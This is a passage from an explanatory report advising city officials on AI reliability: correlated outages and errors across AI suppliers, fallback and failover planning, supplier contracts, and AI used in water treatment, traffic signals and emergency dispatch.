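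The published figures allow a rough test of whether the two services fail independently. Over the 90 days, ChatGPT was down 0.36% of the time and the Claude website 0.6%. If the outages were independent, multiplying these shares would give an expected overlap of 2.8 minutes over the whole period. The actual overlap on that one day was 33 times as long.

The comparison is weaker than it seems. Outages aren't spread evenly over time, so an average of 2.8 minutes a quarter could also mean one 93-minute overlap every eight years. The 93 minutes also include partial faults, which the published percentages appear to discount. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI applied a fix after 34 minutes and later recorded a further period of errors, so ChatGPT may have worked for many users during part of the overlap. If each company had some fault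 for five times as long as its published downtime, the expected overlap would be 25 times as long, or about 70 minutes a quarter, and a 93-minute overlap would be unremarkable.

A simultaneous outage of all three services is much harder to explain as coincidence. If Grok's availability was 99.5%, which is a guess, three independent services would all be down together for less than a second per quarter. Applying the same fivefold allowance for partial faults to all three companies raises that to less than two minutes. At least two of the three services therefore seem unlikely to be independent of each other.

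Claude and Grok are the pair most likely to fail together. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI said its Memphis computing center had an outage and apologized to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Anthropic is one of SpaceXAI's compute partners. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) lists Anthropic as the user of the SpaceXAI-owned chips in that data center, and Weinberg and Wayt's *The 7 Biggest Reveals in SpaceX’s IPO Filing* puts the rent for both Memphis sites at $1.25 billion a month.

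But Anthropic attributed its outage only to "an infrastructure issue". When it announced the deal, Anthropic planned to use Colossus 1 for individual subscribers to Claude's Pro and Max plans, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to use SpaceX’s Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference* (2026). The September fault also affected the API that organizations use, so either the Memphis sites had taken on more work by then, or part of the cause was elsewhere.

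ChatGPT may have failed separately. OpenAI blamed a routing error, and it had said that a routing change caused an earlier outage by overloading part of its capacity for about 40 minutes, with no other company involved. OpenAI was logging almost one incident a day that summer, so the chance of one starting during Claude's outage of nearly three hours was about one in ten, though most of those incidents were presumably smaller than this one. Alternatively, people who had lost Claude and Grok may have rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it, an explanation that ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* attributes to users on X.

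The big cloud companies are less likely to be the cause. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud downtime that day, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, said its services were normal. Some coverage blamed one of Microsoft's cloud regions, but Notebookcheck found no entry for that region in Microsoft's incident history. No supplier has confirmed a common cause.

Most plausibly, Claude and Grok shared a failing site in Memphis, and ChatGPT's trouble was bad luck, a rush of extra users, or both. If a shared cause did explain the whole 93-minute overlap, it would account for 20% of ChatGPT's reported downtime for the quarter and 12% of Claude's. An assumed β of 10% is therefore plausible, although a quarter that stands out because of an overlap will overstate the long-run rate. A city that uses both ChatGPT and Claude should ask the two suppliers whether the products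 share any computing site, and how much spare capacity each has for a sudden rush of users.

### When different models make the same mistake

Two AI systems can also be wrong at the same time while both are running. The simplest reason is that they use the same model, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that separately developed models may share weaknesses too. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) treats the failure of one dominant model and the synchronized failure of several as distinct risks. A city can find a shared model by recording model names on its map, but someone has to test different models to find out whether they err on the same cases.

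*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, pairs agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

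One pair of models in the study, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. Shared training data or a shared underlying model might explain the match. Either way, a city that bought both products for variety would have gained almost none.

Other researchers measure error correlation, ρ (rho), which is 0 when two models' mistakes are unrelated and 1 when they err on exactly the same cases. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, and counted an error whenever a model disagreed with the majority of 100 people. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models on general and academic questions. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*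 (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studied 15 openly available models, using simple classifiers on each model's internal activity to tell whether it treated a statement as true.

| Study | Same developer | Different developers |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Kohli | 0.39 for all pairs together | |

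The tasks differ too much to compare across rows, but within each row, switching developers lowers the correlation only modestly. None of the studies used city paperwork, so the figures for pay slips or permit drawings could be higher or lower.

Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for what a given correlation costs. If two models each err on a share p of the cases, both err on

p² + ρp(1 − p)

of them. Suppose the invented city had two models judge each benefit application, sent disagreements to a caseworker, and each model was wrong about eligibility 10% of the time. If the errors were independent, both models would be wrong on 1% of applications, or about 3 of the 300 that arrive in a week. With ρ = 0.26, they would both be wrong on 3.3%, or about 10 a week, and no caseworker would get an alert because the models would agree.

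Choosing both models from one developer, with ρ = 0.36, would raise the number of joint errors to about 13. Halving each model's error rate would help far more, cutting joint errors from 10 to between 4 and 5. Gorbett and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. In their data, pairing models from different developers changed the rate of shared errors by about one percentage point at most. So a city that wants a second model as a check should care more about its accuracy on the city's own documents than about who made it. The formula also works for outages. With p = 0.5% and ρ = 0.1, it gives 4.6 hours of joint downtime a year, the same as the common-cause formula with β = 10%.

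Adding models helps less than one might expect because their errors are correlated. Kohli uses the formula n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) to convert n votes with correlation ρ into an equivalent number of independent votes. With ρ = 0.39, two models are worth about 1.4 independent votes, nine are worth about 2.2, and no number of models would be worth more than 2.6. All nine models were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, while fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, which is good but less certain than one might suppose from nine matching answers.

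Chen extended the test to 67 models from 21 developers and found that all of them failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). No method of choosing among their answers could have got those problems right. A calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%, so a low correlation between two models doesn't rule out shared failures. With only 17 cases, though, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and any errors in the answer key would also make every model look wrong on those problems.

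### Why the errors coincide, and whether it matters

Models learn from overlapping data with similar methods. Developers also use distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the output of a larger one. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) argues that the smaller model can inherit exploitable defects along with the skills, so different models may share the same weaknesses. An official could also ask suppliers whether their models were distilled from other models.

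Programs written by different AI models can also fail in the same ways. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which programs by 12 different models failed the same tests much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Taking a majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as expected. If two AI suppliers let models write much of their connecting software, their outages could become correlated too, though this is speculation.

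Researchers disagree about how much sharing a developer makes models behave alike. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 stock-trading scenarios and removed the part of each decision that followed the share's true value. The remaining behavior was more similar between more capable models, but sharing a developer had no significant effect. Kim and colleagues did find an effect, and their evidence is stronger on this point because Ross and colleagues compared only 21 pairs of models. Both studies found that better models resemble each other more, so the problem may not go away as models improve.

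Ross and colleagues also ran a simulated market in which the traders received false commentary saying that the share was overvalued. All three models traded in the right direction every time when the commentary was neutral, but only 42% to 68% of the time, depending on the model, when it was false. The same bad input misled different models, which suggests that a city should include shared documents on its map as well as shared machines. In the invented city, one such document might be a page about rent assistance that both the chatbot and the staff assistant use.

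Splitting services into separate accounts on one model is a partial remedy. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two economists in the US Federal Reserve system, presents a mathematical model of many AI agents that share a foundation model. In it, separating the agents limits how far a problem can spread between them, but a fault in the foundation model still reaches them all, however many there are. The numbers are illustrative, so the paper supports the reasoning but doesn't estimate the size of the risk.

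In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) think the case against shared models is overstated. They reject a quick analogy with farming, where planting one crop raises the risk of losing the whole harvest. They also doubt that using one algorithm everywhere makes the same people more likely to be turned away everywhere. Kim and colleagues tested a version of this second concern by simulating employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 employers each used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the employers had picked applicants at random. Similarities between the models can't account for that whole gap, because all the employers had the same job description and good recruiters would also agree that some applicants were unsuitable.

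One advantage of sharing a model is that staff who find a misread benefits rule can correct it for every service at once. But they have to find the error first, and a second model's agreement is weak evidence that there is no error. The invented city could estimate the correlation between its models' errors, ρ, by running 200 closed benefit cases through both models. If each model erred on 20 cases and they shared 7 of those errors, ρ would be about 0.28. A sample of this size gives only a rough figure, and caseworkers must have decided the cases without AI, or the decisions used to check the models would already contain its mistakes.

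## Keeping services running when the AI platform fails

An official who expects permit intake to be down for about 113 hours a year has to decide what residents and staff will do during those hours. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* tells organizations to identify their essential functions, set recovery objectives and priorities, and assign roles. It makes sense to set the recovery objectives first, because a fallback that takes a day to start may be fine for a chatbot but too slow for emergency rent payments.

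### How long each service may be down

NIST uses three terms for the limits on downtime and data loss. The maximum tolerable downtime is the longest a service can stop before the harm becomes unacceptable. The recovery time objective is the deadline for getting the system or a substitute working. It has to be shorter than the maximum tolerable downtime because staff then need time to clear the backlog. The recovery point objective limits how much recent data the city can lose, so a one-hour objective means losing at most the last hour's entries.

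The invented city might choose these values, which are also invented:

| Service | Longest tolerable stop | Fallback running within | Data the city may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident chatbot | 3 working days | 1 hour | One day of conversations |
| Permit intake | 2 working days | 4 hours | One hour of staff notes, but no applications |
| Benefit intake | 1 working day | 2 hours | Nothing that an applicant has sent |
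| Staff assistant | 5 working days | No fallback | One day of drafts |

Benefit intake, the most critical of the four services, can be down for the least time and lose the least data. The website has to save each pay slip in the city's own database before the AI platform reads it, so that the city loses nothing applicants send. If uploads went straight to the platform, an outage could erase an application that the applicant believes the city has received.

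Shelby would add a limit on wrong answers, because a limit on downtime doesn't catch them. The city could run 50 different closed benefit cases through the model each week. If the model normally gets 5 wrong, the city might hand the work to caseworkers when it gets 10 wrong. With that limit, chance alone would cause about one false alarm a year.

### Choosing a fallback

A second model from another supplier keeps a service closest to normal. It protects against an outage, a bad update or a legal order that affects only the first supplier. On a pay-per-use account, it costs little while idle, apart from the staff time to keep it ready. But the city has no guarantee of capacity if thousands of other customers switch at once. Some suppliers sell reserved capacity. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock introduces Reserved Service tier* (2025) describes a plan in which customers reserve capacity for one or three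 months at a fixed price. The plan's uptime target is only 99.5%, and the city pays for the capacity even if it never uses it.

A smaller model on the city's own hardware would keep working if every outside AI supplier failed. The city would have to buy suitable servers and, more importantly, employ someone who can run them. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined 705 failures reported by users of openly available models and found that the main problems came from the surrounding software, configuration and deployment, not from flaws in the models. In the invented city, the one person who looks after the AI platform would have to keep the backup running while dealing with the outage. A small model may also make more mistakes, so the city might use it only for simple jobs, such as checking that a permit application includes every required document.

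Fixed web pages and forms are much cheaper. The city could replace the chat window with links to its most-visited pages, which are the source of the chatbot's answers. This needs no model, so it also works when the city has switched the AI off because of wrong answers or an attack. But the pages may be out of date, and a form can fail if something it depends on is down, such as the email system that delivers its contents.

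Staff with phones and paper can handle cases that no form anticipates, but they are expensive and are the fallback most likely to exist only in the plan. Shelby argues that a fallback that is "documented but not resourced" is not a control, because people can take over only if the organization still employs enough of them and they practice working without the AI. For example, a staffed call center can back up a customer chatbot until managers see the chatbot doing well and shrink the call center. Jacksonville, which may reduce its staff as it adopts AI, could be tempted to do the same.

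A city can calculate whether it has enough staff to cover an outage. Suppose a caseworker in the invented city needs 30 minutes to process a benefit application by hand, and the city can spare three caseworkers for six hours a day each. They would process 36 of the 60 applications that arrive each day, so after a three-day outage, 72 would be waiting. If the same team can process 80 a day with the AI, it would need almost four days to catch up.

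The invented city could reasonably replace the chatbot with fixed web pages and the information line, handle permits through an online form and a queue, and have caseworkers handle benefits. Employees can do without the AI staff assistant for a week. If half of the 400 daily chatbot users phoned instead, and each call took six minutes, the information line would need 20 more hours of staff time a day. The city would have to find three or four people available at short notice to answer phones.

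### Switching suppliers automatically

In a city with ten times as many applications, staff could not absorb the work, so a second supplier becomes more attractive. Ranganathan and colleagues recommend automatic switching as a quick way to recover from faults in AI hosting. A program called a gateway sits between the city's services and its AI suppliers and works roughly as follows:

1. The gateway sends the main supplier a short test question every minute and counts how many real requests fail.
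2. If, for example, half the requests fail within two minutes, the gateway stops sending real requests to that supplier. Engineers call this cut-off a circuit breaker. It spares residents a long wait for an error and avoids adding to the load on a supplier that is already in trouble.
3. The gateway sends each request, along with the earlier conversation, to the second supplier.
4. After a pause, the gateway tries a few requests on the main supplier. If they succeed, it gradually moves the rest back.

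The health check can miss a fault when the server reports success but the content is damaged. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a fault in which two requests from one conversation arrived together and one overwrote the other's record. The model then answered without part of what the user had said, and every standard check still passed. A test question whose answer appears only in a city document would catch more faults than checking that the server responds, but it would probably miss one like this.

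Switching to a backup model can also lose the conversation. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) simulated 750 failures in which a user asked about something mentioned earlier, such as a date. When the gateway forwarded the whole conversation, the backup model answered correctly 744 times. When it forwarded only the last message, the backup model never answered correctly. That second result was inevitable because that version of the gateway was built to discard the history. The researchers also work for a company that sells gateways. A city should still check that the gateway it buys forwards the whole conversation, since a resident halfway through a benefit application would otherwise have to start again.

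At first, the test program also put fragments of one user's conversation into another's. It worked almost perfectly with five conversations at a time, but with 100 this fault cut the success rate to about 28%. In a benefit service, the same fault could show one family's income to another. The city should therefore test switching at the volume it expects on a busy day.

The second supplier may also limit how many requests it accepts. One supplier in the same project allowed 15 a minute on its free plan. When 100 conversations switched to it at once, the gateway retried all the rejected requests together every two seconds, so the limit never had time to reset. The usual remedy is to wait about twice as long after each failure and add a random fraction of a second. This spreads out the retries but doesn't raise the supplier's limit, so the last of the 100 users would still wait about six minutes.

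Agents need an extra precaution against repeating actions. If the permit agent requests a refund from the payment system and the connection fails before the reply arrives, the refund may already have gone through. A second model that picks up the task could issue it again. The city can prevent this by giving every refund a unique number and having the payment system reject repeats.

### Getting the second supplier ready

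A city can switch to a backup within seconds only if it has spent months preparing. *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* (Slater-Robins, 2026) lists what AI adds to an ordinary recovery plan: the models and searchable documents an organization controls, its prompts and configurations, its login systems, and other companies' APIs. A city can't restore a supplier's model, but it can keep its own copies of most of the rest.

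The prompts, or standing instructions, that a city's software gives one model don't always work equally well on another. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), accuracy fell by 1.4% on average when tuned prompts were moved among 11 models, but individual results can differ widely from that average. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), the prompt that helped its own model most made five of seven other models worse, while a different model's prompt improved all seven. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), prompts usually worked on other models, but one model's prompt worked on none of the five others.

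Models differ in how well they follow the same rules. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) measured compliance differences of up to 3.3 percentage points between models under pressure. If the same gap applied to benefit intake, switching models would change the handling of about 2 of the 60 applications a day. The studies didn't use city paperwork, so the official has to run the city's own test cases through the second model and adjust the prompt for it.

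The second supplier also needs working accounts, a connection to the permit and benefit records, and approval to handle the same data. Data rules like San Francisco's can block a change of supplier even if the software works. Revising such a rule during an outage would mean reviewing a supplier's privacy terms in a hurry.

### Rehearsing an outage

Ticong suggests removing the main model from a workflow as a drill, to see whether employees can finish the same task without requesting new access, rebuilding prompts or waiting for engineers. The drill can reveal gaps in logins, permissions, data transfer and training that a review of the written plan would miss.

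In the hypothetical city, the technology office might test whether benefit intake can work without the AI platform by blocking its access at 9 a.m. on a quiet Wednesday. Three caseworkers would have two hours to process copies of 12 closed applications, so mistakes wouldn't affect any applicants. If each application takes 30 minutes, they should finish all 12.

Suppose they finish seven. Two caseworkers couldn't open the uploaded pay slips because they normally reach them through the AI platform's login. One application was in Vietnamese, and the team had relied on the AI for translation. Each application actually took about 51 minutes, so in an outage the team would process 21 applications a day instead of 36. The city can now give the caseworkers direct access to the uploads, arrange for an interpreter, and repeat the drill. Running it twice a year seems reasonable for a service this important,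 because staff leave and software changes.

A harder version also removes email and Teams, which some governments lost in Microsoft's November outage. The Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that advises governments on security, wants them to treat outages as a "new normal" and plan backup communications (Quinlan, 2026, *AI is supercharging vulnerability discovery*). During the November outages, attackers registered web addresses that resembled real ones and used them to spread malicious software. Employees therefore need the backup phone numbers and web addresses in advance, ideally on a printed list, so they don't have to trust a link sent during an outage.

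The drill should include the return to normal operation. Slater-Robins asks how an organization knows that a recovered AI system is fit for use. The city could rerun its test cases before reconnecting the platform. Staff would then enter the paper applications into the database and look for people who applied twice because they hadn't heard back.

### One supplier or two

The main arguments for using a single supplier are that a large supplier can afford a far better security team than a city can, and that the city has fewer systems to patch and fewer contracts, privacy terms and logs to oversee.

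The point about security teams is true, but it only supports choosing strong suppliers, since a second large company would also have a good team. Patching is a growing burden. According to Quinlan, new disclosures of software flaws rose from about 4,274 in October 2025 to 17,060 in October 2026. About 90% are not practically exploitable, but staff still have to pick out the remaining 1,700 or so in one month. On a hosted AI platform, the supplier does most of this work, so the patching argument is stronger against a city-run model or gateway than against a second hosted service. Oversight is the most convincing of the three reasons, because the work grows with each supplier.

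Critics of relying on one supplier point to shared failures, lock-in and weak bargaining power. A second supplier helps with shared failures, but in the invented city it would cut downtime for permit intake by only about a third.

An AI supplier can become unavailable for political or legal reasons. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately and gave the Pentagon six months, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. The General Services Administration (GSA), the federal purchasing agency, removed Anthropic from its main contract schedule that day. State and local governments can also buy AI through this schedule, FedScoop notes. The order didn't bind cities, but it closed one of their purchasing routes. GSA restored Anthropic after a court paused the order on March 26. A city that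 lost its supplier for a month couldn't meet a recovery target measured in hours unless it had another way to do the work.

Low prices may make lock-in worse. Under an agreement GSA (2025) announced, each federal agency could get Claude for $1 for up to a year. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reports that AI companies offered such deals hoping for wide uptake and that the February order ended this one. When an introductory price expires, a customer whose staff and software depend on the product is in a poor position to bargain. The Federation of American Scientists warns that public AI purchases can lock in choices for years, with some contracts lasting a decade or more. A city of 150,000 will always be a small customer, but it can strengthen its position somewhat by keeping a tested alternative, which it doesn't have to run all year.

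A second supplier reduces outages because the service stops only if both are down, but it also gives attackers a second way in. If both suppliers hold the city's data, a break-in at either one can expose it. For example, if each supplier had a hypothetical 2% chance of such a break-in in a year, independently of the other, the city's risk would rise from 2% to almost 4%.

The gateway adds a third target because it holds the keys to both suppliers. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular gateway, that stole passwords and keys when installed. *Incident Report* (2026), from the software distributor PyPI, says these versions were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes and were downloaded more than 119,000 times. The attack may have exposed credentials from over 2,500 organizations, according to eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials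 Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026). A city that had installed LiteLLM to protect itself from outages could have had its keys stolen this way.

PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the latest version automatically. It recommends specifying an exact version and checking the file against a known fingerprint, or waiting a few days before installing anything new. A three-day wait would have avoided this attack, though urgent security fixes need an exception. A city can also withhold stored data from the second supplier and give that supplier access to case files only when the city needs to switch. The switch then takes longer, which may be acceptable for a service that can be down for two hours.

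The gateway can also become a single point of failure. *FailureAtlas* includes a fault in which a gateway counted requests in progress but never subtracted those that failed because of a supplier's error. The count stayed at its limit, so the gateway refused further requests even after the supplier had recovered.

For the invented city, one main supplier with rehearsed fallbacks that don't use AI seems better than two suppliers running all year. The fallbacks are cheap, they also work when the city no longer trusts the AI, and they don't give another company access to residents' pay slips. If staff can't handle the volume without AI, a large city should probably prepare a second supplier for its most urgent services and accept the extra oversight this requires.

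### What to put in the contract

A small city can use the GovAI Coalition's standard clauses, which are meant to "give agencies more teeth on AI-specific issues", instead of writing its own. The Open Contracting Partnership, which advises governments on purchasing, cautions that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or cause them to fail. Notice periods and data export are probably easier to win than full compensation for an outage.

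The contract should have a separate clause on notice of model changes. Microsoft (2025) promises at least 90 days' notice before making its service level agreement significantly worse, but this doesn't cover changes to the model. A city could ask for 90 days' notice before the supplier withdraws a model and 30 days before it replaces one version with another, with access to both versions in between. The city would then have time to run the test cases and adjust prompts. The National Law Review also recommends including a way to update the contract after a major model change.

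The California Department of Technology's model contract terms, *Generative AI (GenAI) Special Provisions* (2025), require the supplier to keep tracking the accuracy, relevance and bias of the AI's output after launch, and to share the measurements and the underlying output on request. A city with such a clause could compare the supplier's figures with those from its own weekly test.

To move to another supplier, the invented city would need to export its prompts, settings, conversation records and logs, as well as its uploaded files, in a format that other software can read. It would also need the right to keep using anything the supplier customized for it. IPO's *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services* (2026) covers portability and termination rights together with the ownership of customizations. The contract should set a deadline for the export and allow a trial export every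 year, which the city can combine with a drill.

A service level agreement states how much availability the supplier promises and what it owes if it falls short, usually a credit worth a percentage of the monthly fee. The table compares Microsoft's terms for email and AI models with those in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023), which covers Amazon's service for renting AI models.

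| Availability in the month | Downtime in 30 days | Exchange Online | Microsoft's AI models | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 99.9% | Over 43 minutes | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| Below 99% | Over 7.2 hours | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Below 95% | Over 36 hours | 100% | 25% | 100% |

An outage as long as Microsoft's in November would entitle a customer to a credit of up to half the monthly fee for email, but only a quarter of the fee for AI models. Microsoft and Amazon both make credits the only remedy, and Microsoft states that they don't cover operating costs. Microsoft gives no credit for failures caused by government action or, for most services, for slow responses. Amazon gives none when underlying software makes a model inoperable. Both companies measure availability by counting requests that return an error, so a model that gives wrong answers all month counts as fully available.

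The customer has to claim the credit, and Amazon requires logs that document the errors. Amazon treats any five-minute period without a request as fully available, and Microsoft does the same for each minute. If the city's gateway stopped sending requests to a failed supplier, most of the outage would therefore count as available time. Sending the test question every minute prevents this, so it also preserves the city's claim.

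Suppose the invented city pays $3,000 a month for its models under Microsoft's terms, and they fail for eight hours on a working day. Availability for the month drops to 98.9%, so the city gets a $750 credit. If its staff spend 45 extra hours on phones and paperwork at $50 an hour, the outage costs the city $2,250, or $1,500 after the credit. The credit also wouldn't help a family whose rent payment was late because of the outage.

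## AI in water, power, traffic and emergency dispatch

Mistakes in a city's water supply are usually harder to undo than a wrong letter or refund, because the city can't take back water that residents have already drunk. Water plants, power stations and traffic signals run on operational technology, the computers and controllers that operate physical equipment. AI has begun to appear in these systems and on the phone lines of emergency dispatch centers. The risk depends largely on whether the AI advises an operator or changes settings itself.

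### From sensors up to the office

Engineers often describe operational technology with the Purdue model, which sorts it into levels by distance from the physical process. In a water plant, a sensor measures the chlorine in the water, and a nearby controller sets the speed of the pump that adds chlorine. Operators watch the readings on a screen and can change the controller's target. A database stores readings from the whole site, and the office computers for billing and email are on a higher level.

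The table is based on *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote with Australia's cyber agency and seven other bodies.

| Level | What it contains | Typical AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, pumps, valves | Supplies data for models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small models that spot odd readings or maintain a safe state |
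| 2 | Operators' screens for one process | Early warning of equipment faults |
| 3 | Site-wide systems and stored readings | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Office and business networks | Language models and agents for analysis and paperwork |

The AI in levels 0 to 3 is mostly predictive machine learning, which uses past readings to forecast a number, such as the amount of chlorine the water will need. Such a model has no written instructions that an attacker could override with prompt injection, although false readings can make its forecasts wrong. It may also share nothing with the AI platform at city hall, but the city should check, because both could run in the same cloud region.

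Language models are mostly used in levels 4 and 5, but utilities are trying them closer to the equipment. *Water utilities aren't just adopting AI*, published by the water technology vendor Xylem, describes pilots at Virginia's Hampton Roads Sanitation District, which has 14 wastewater plants. The district has tried using generative AI to manage power use and chemical dosing.

### AI that advises an operator

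Operators at a wastewater plant in Wilmington, Delaware, used to add extra disinfectant as a precaution, because laboratory results for bacteria take one to three days. A model now combines weather data with the plant's dosing history and sends them eight recommendations a day. According to Wastewater Digest's *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants*, the plant is on track to save about $250,000 a year, or 20% of its chemical costs. A plant in Pima County, Arizona, cut its disinfectant feed rate by 49%. Both plants have stayed within their permits. The figures come from engineers at Jacobs, which supplies such tools, so they may be somewhat favorable.

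Pima County's operators follow the dosing recommendations nearly 100% of the time, while operators in Woonsocket, Rhode Island, initially followed theirs about 40% of the time. Near-total acceptance may mean the advice is excellent, or that people have stopped checking it. At Wilmington's pace, 8 to 24 recommendations go out before a laboratory result shows whether the first dose worked. An operator who accepts everything would give little protection against a bad model. A utility could test whether its operators still check the advice by including some obviously wrong recommendations in a training exercise and counting how many they decline.

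Zito and Wagner (2026), two executives who work on AI products and consulting, told wastewater operators at a July workshop to think of AI as "a second screen you can ignore". They advised against handing process control to software. If operators can ignore the AI, an outage also does little harm, as long as they still know how to choose a dose without it.

Public accounts of AI at city-owned electric utilities seem to be scarcer. CISA notes that equipment makers are building AI into their devices, including models that forecast the frequency of the power grid, which shifts when supply and demand don't match. It also describes a fictional case where AI forecasts generator failures 30 days ahead. Forecasting failures would be a sensible first use of AI for a town, because a false warning might make it replace a part too early, and a missed warning leaves it no worse off than before if regular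 inspections continue.

### AI that changes a setting

In Drayton Valley, Alberta, Canada, software automatically adjusts chemical dosing at the drinking-water plant throughout the day. Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley's Water Operations* reports a possible 13% cut in chemical use and 15% less water wasted in cleaning the filters. The software uses reinforcement learning, so it improves by trying settings and measuring the results. Trial and error is risky with a public water supply, so the earlier pilot plant sent all its treated water to the sewer, as Amii's *ISL Adapt* explains.

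RLCore, the company behind the software, launched a product called RLTune in 2026 that can also adjust pumps and the blowers that aerate wastewater. In WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*, its co-founder Martha White says people don't have time to change a dosing rate every five minutes. At that pace the software could make 288 changes a day, so no operator could approve each one. Operators instead have to watch the results and take over when necessary, which they can do at any time. They may have information that the software lacks, such as an upcoming football game that will cause a surge in demand.

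According to Water Online's *Carollo Engineers To Lead Full-Scale Application Of Machine Learning To Wastewater Disinfection*, a project announced in August 2026 will test machine-learning control of wastewater disinfection at full scale in a large plant, with the Los Angeles County Sanitation Districts as a partner.

AI already adjusts traffic signals in Beijing and Shanghai. Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) describes a system at 19 junctions that lengthens green lights by 1 to 15 seconds when traffic builds up. Average speed rose by about 21% in an area with 13 of these junctions. Shanghai uses an AI agent at more than 1,200 junctions, and Xinhua reports an average gain of 4.1% there. The smaller figure may be closer to what a city should expect, since trials tend to start where traffic is worst. Both reports come from Chinese state media, and neither mentions a comparison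 with similar junctions that kept their old timing.

In the United States, a traffic signal cabinet normally contains a separate device that switches the intersection to flashing lights if conflicting directions get a green at once. If that device works independently of the AI, a bad timing plan is more likely to cause a traffic jam than a collision.

### AI on emergency phone lines

Mistakes in emergency call handling can also kill people, although it isn't strictly operational technology. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of 911 centers are using, piloting or evaluating AI, so the share that already depends on it is smaller. The 740 emergency communications professionals in the survey thought AI should start with routine tasks such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. Translation seems riskier than the other two, because a mistranslated address could send an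 ambulance to the wrong street.

The Salt Lake Valley dispatch center in Utah receives about 850,000 calls a year, of which 600,000 are non-emergency. About 70% of those are routine, such as questions about office hours. KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line* reports the center planned to have AI answer its non-emergency lines in 30 languages starting December 4, 2026, while trained dispatchers kept answering 911. If a caller describes an emergency, the AI is supposed to transfer the call to a dispatcher immediately.

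Whether to make that transfer is the AI's most important decision. If 1% of the non-emergency calls, or 6,000 a year, were really emergencies, and the AI failed to transfer 1 in 200 of them, 30 people a year would not reach a dispatcher when they needed one. Both rates are invented, but a center could estimate its own by reviewing recordings and making test calls in which someone describes an emergency calmly or indirectly. An unnecessary transfer takes a minute or two of a dispatcher's time, so Salt Lake is right to make the system very sensitive.

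Two other centers use AI for non-emergency calls. *Colo. Police Department to Use AI Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) reports that Boulder's police adopted an AI agent so that dispatchers could spend more time on urgent calls. CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* describes a system in Lake County that handled more than 35,000 calls within months, during a critical staffing shortage.

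A shortage of staff also makes an AI outage harder to handle. Salt Lake's routine calls average 48 an hour, and if they all returned to dispatchers at once, they could delay answers to 911 calls. As a fallback, a recorded message could tell people with an emergency to dial 911, refer routine questions to the website, and let other callers wait for a person.

### What the December 2025 guidance asks of a town utility

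The guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary and has four principles. The first is to understand AI, including how it fails. A model may become less accurate as conditions move away from its training data, for example after a town opens a new well. Frequent false alarms may distract operators or lead to needless shutdowns. Utilities should train staff to check the AI's output against other sensors or their own observations, and to know what to do when it is wrong.

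A utility should also justify using AI before buying it. If an ordinary controller can already add chlorine in proportion to water flow, the AI has to offer something more. The utility then has to question the vendor, because some devices come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work. CISA recommends asking where the model runs and whether the device works without the vendor's cloud. Operators should be able to switch AI features off. Plant diagrams and settings need particular protection because they remain useful to attackers for years.

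The third principle covers governance and testing. A small utility could name one person to approve changes to the model and another who can take it out of service. Tests should begin on equipment that serves no customers, as in Drayton Valley's pilot. The utility should also decide in advance how poor the output can get before the plant returns to ordinary automation. International AI standards offer limited help because they mostly address office systems.

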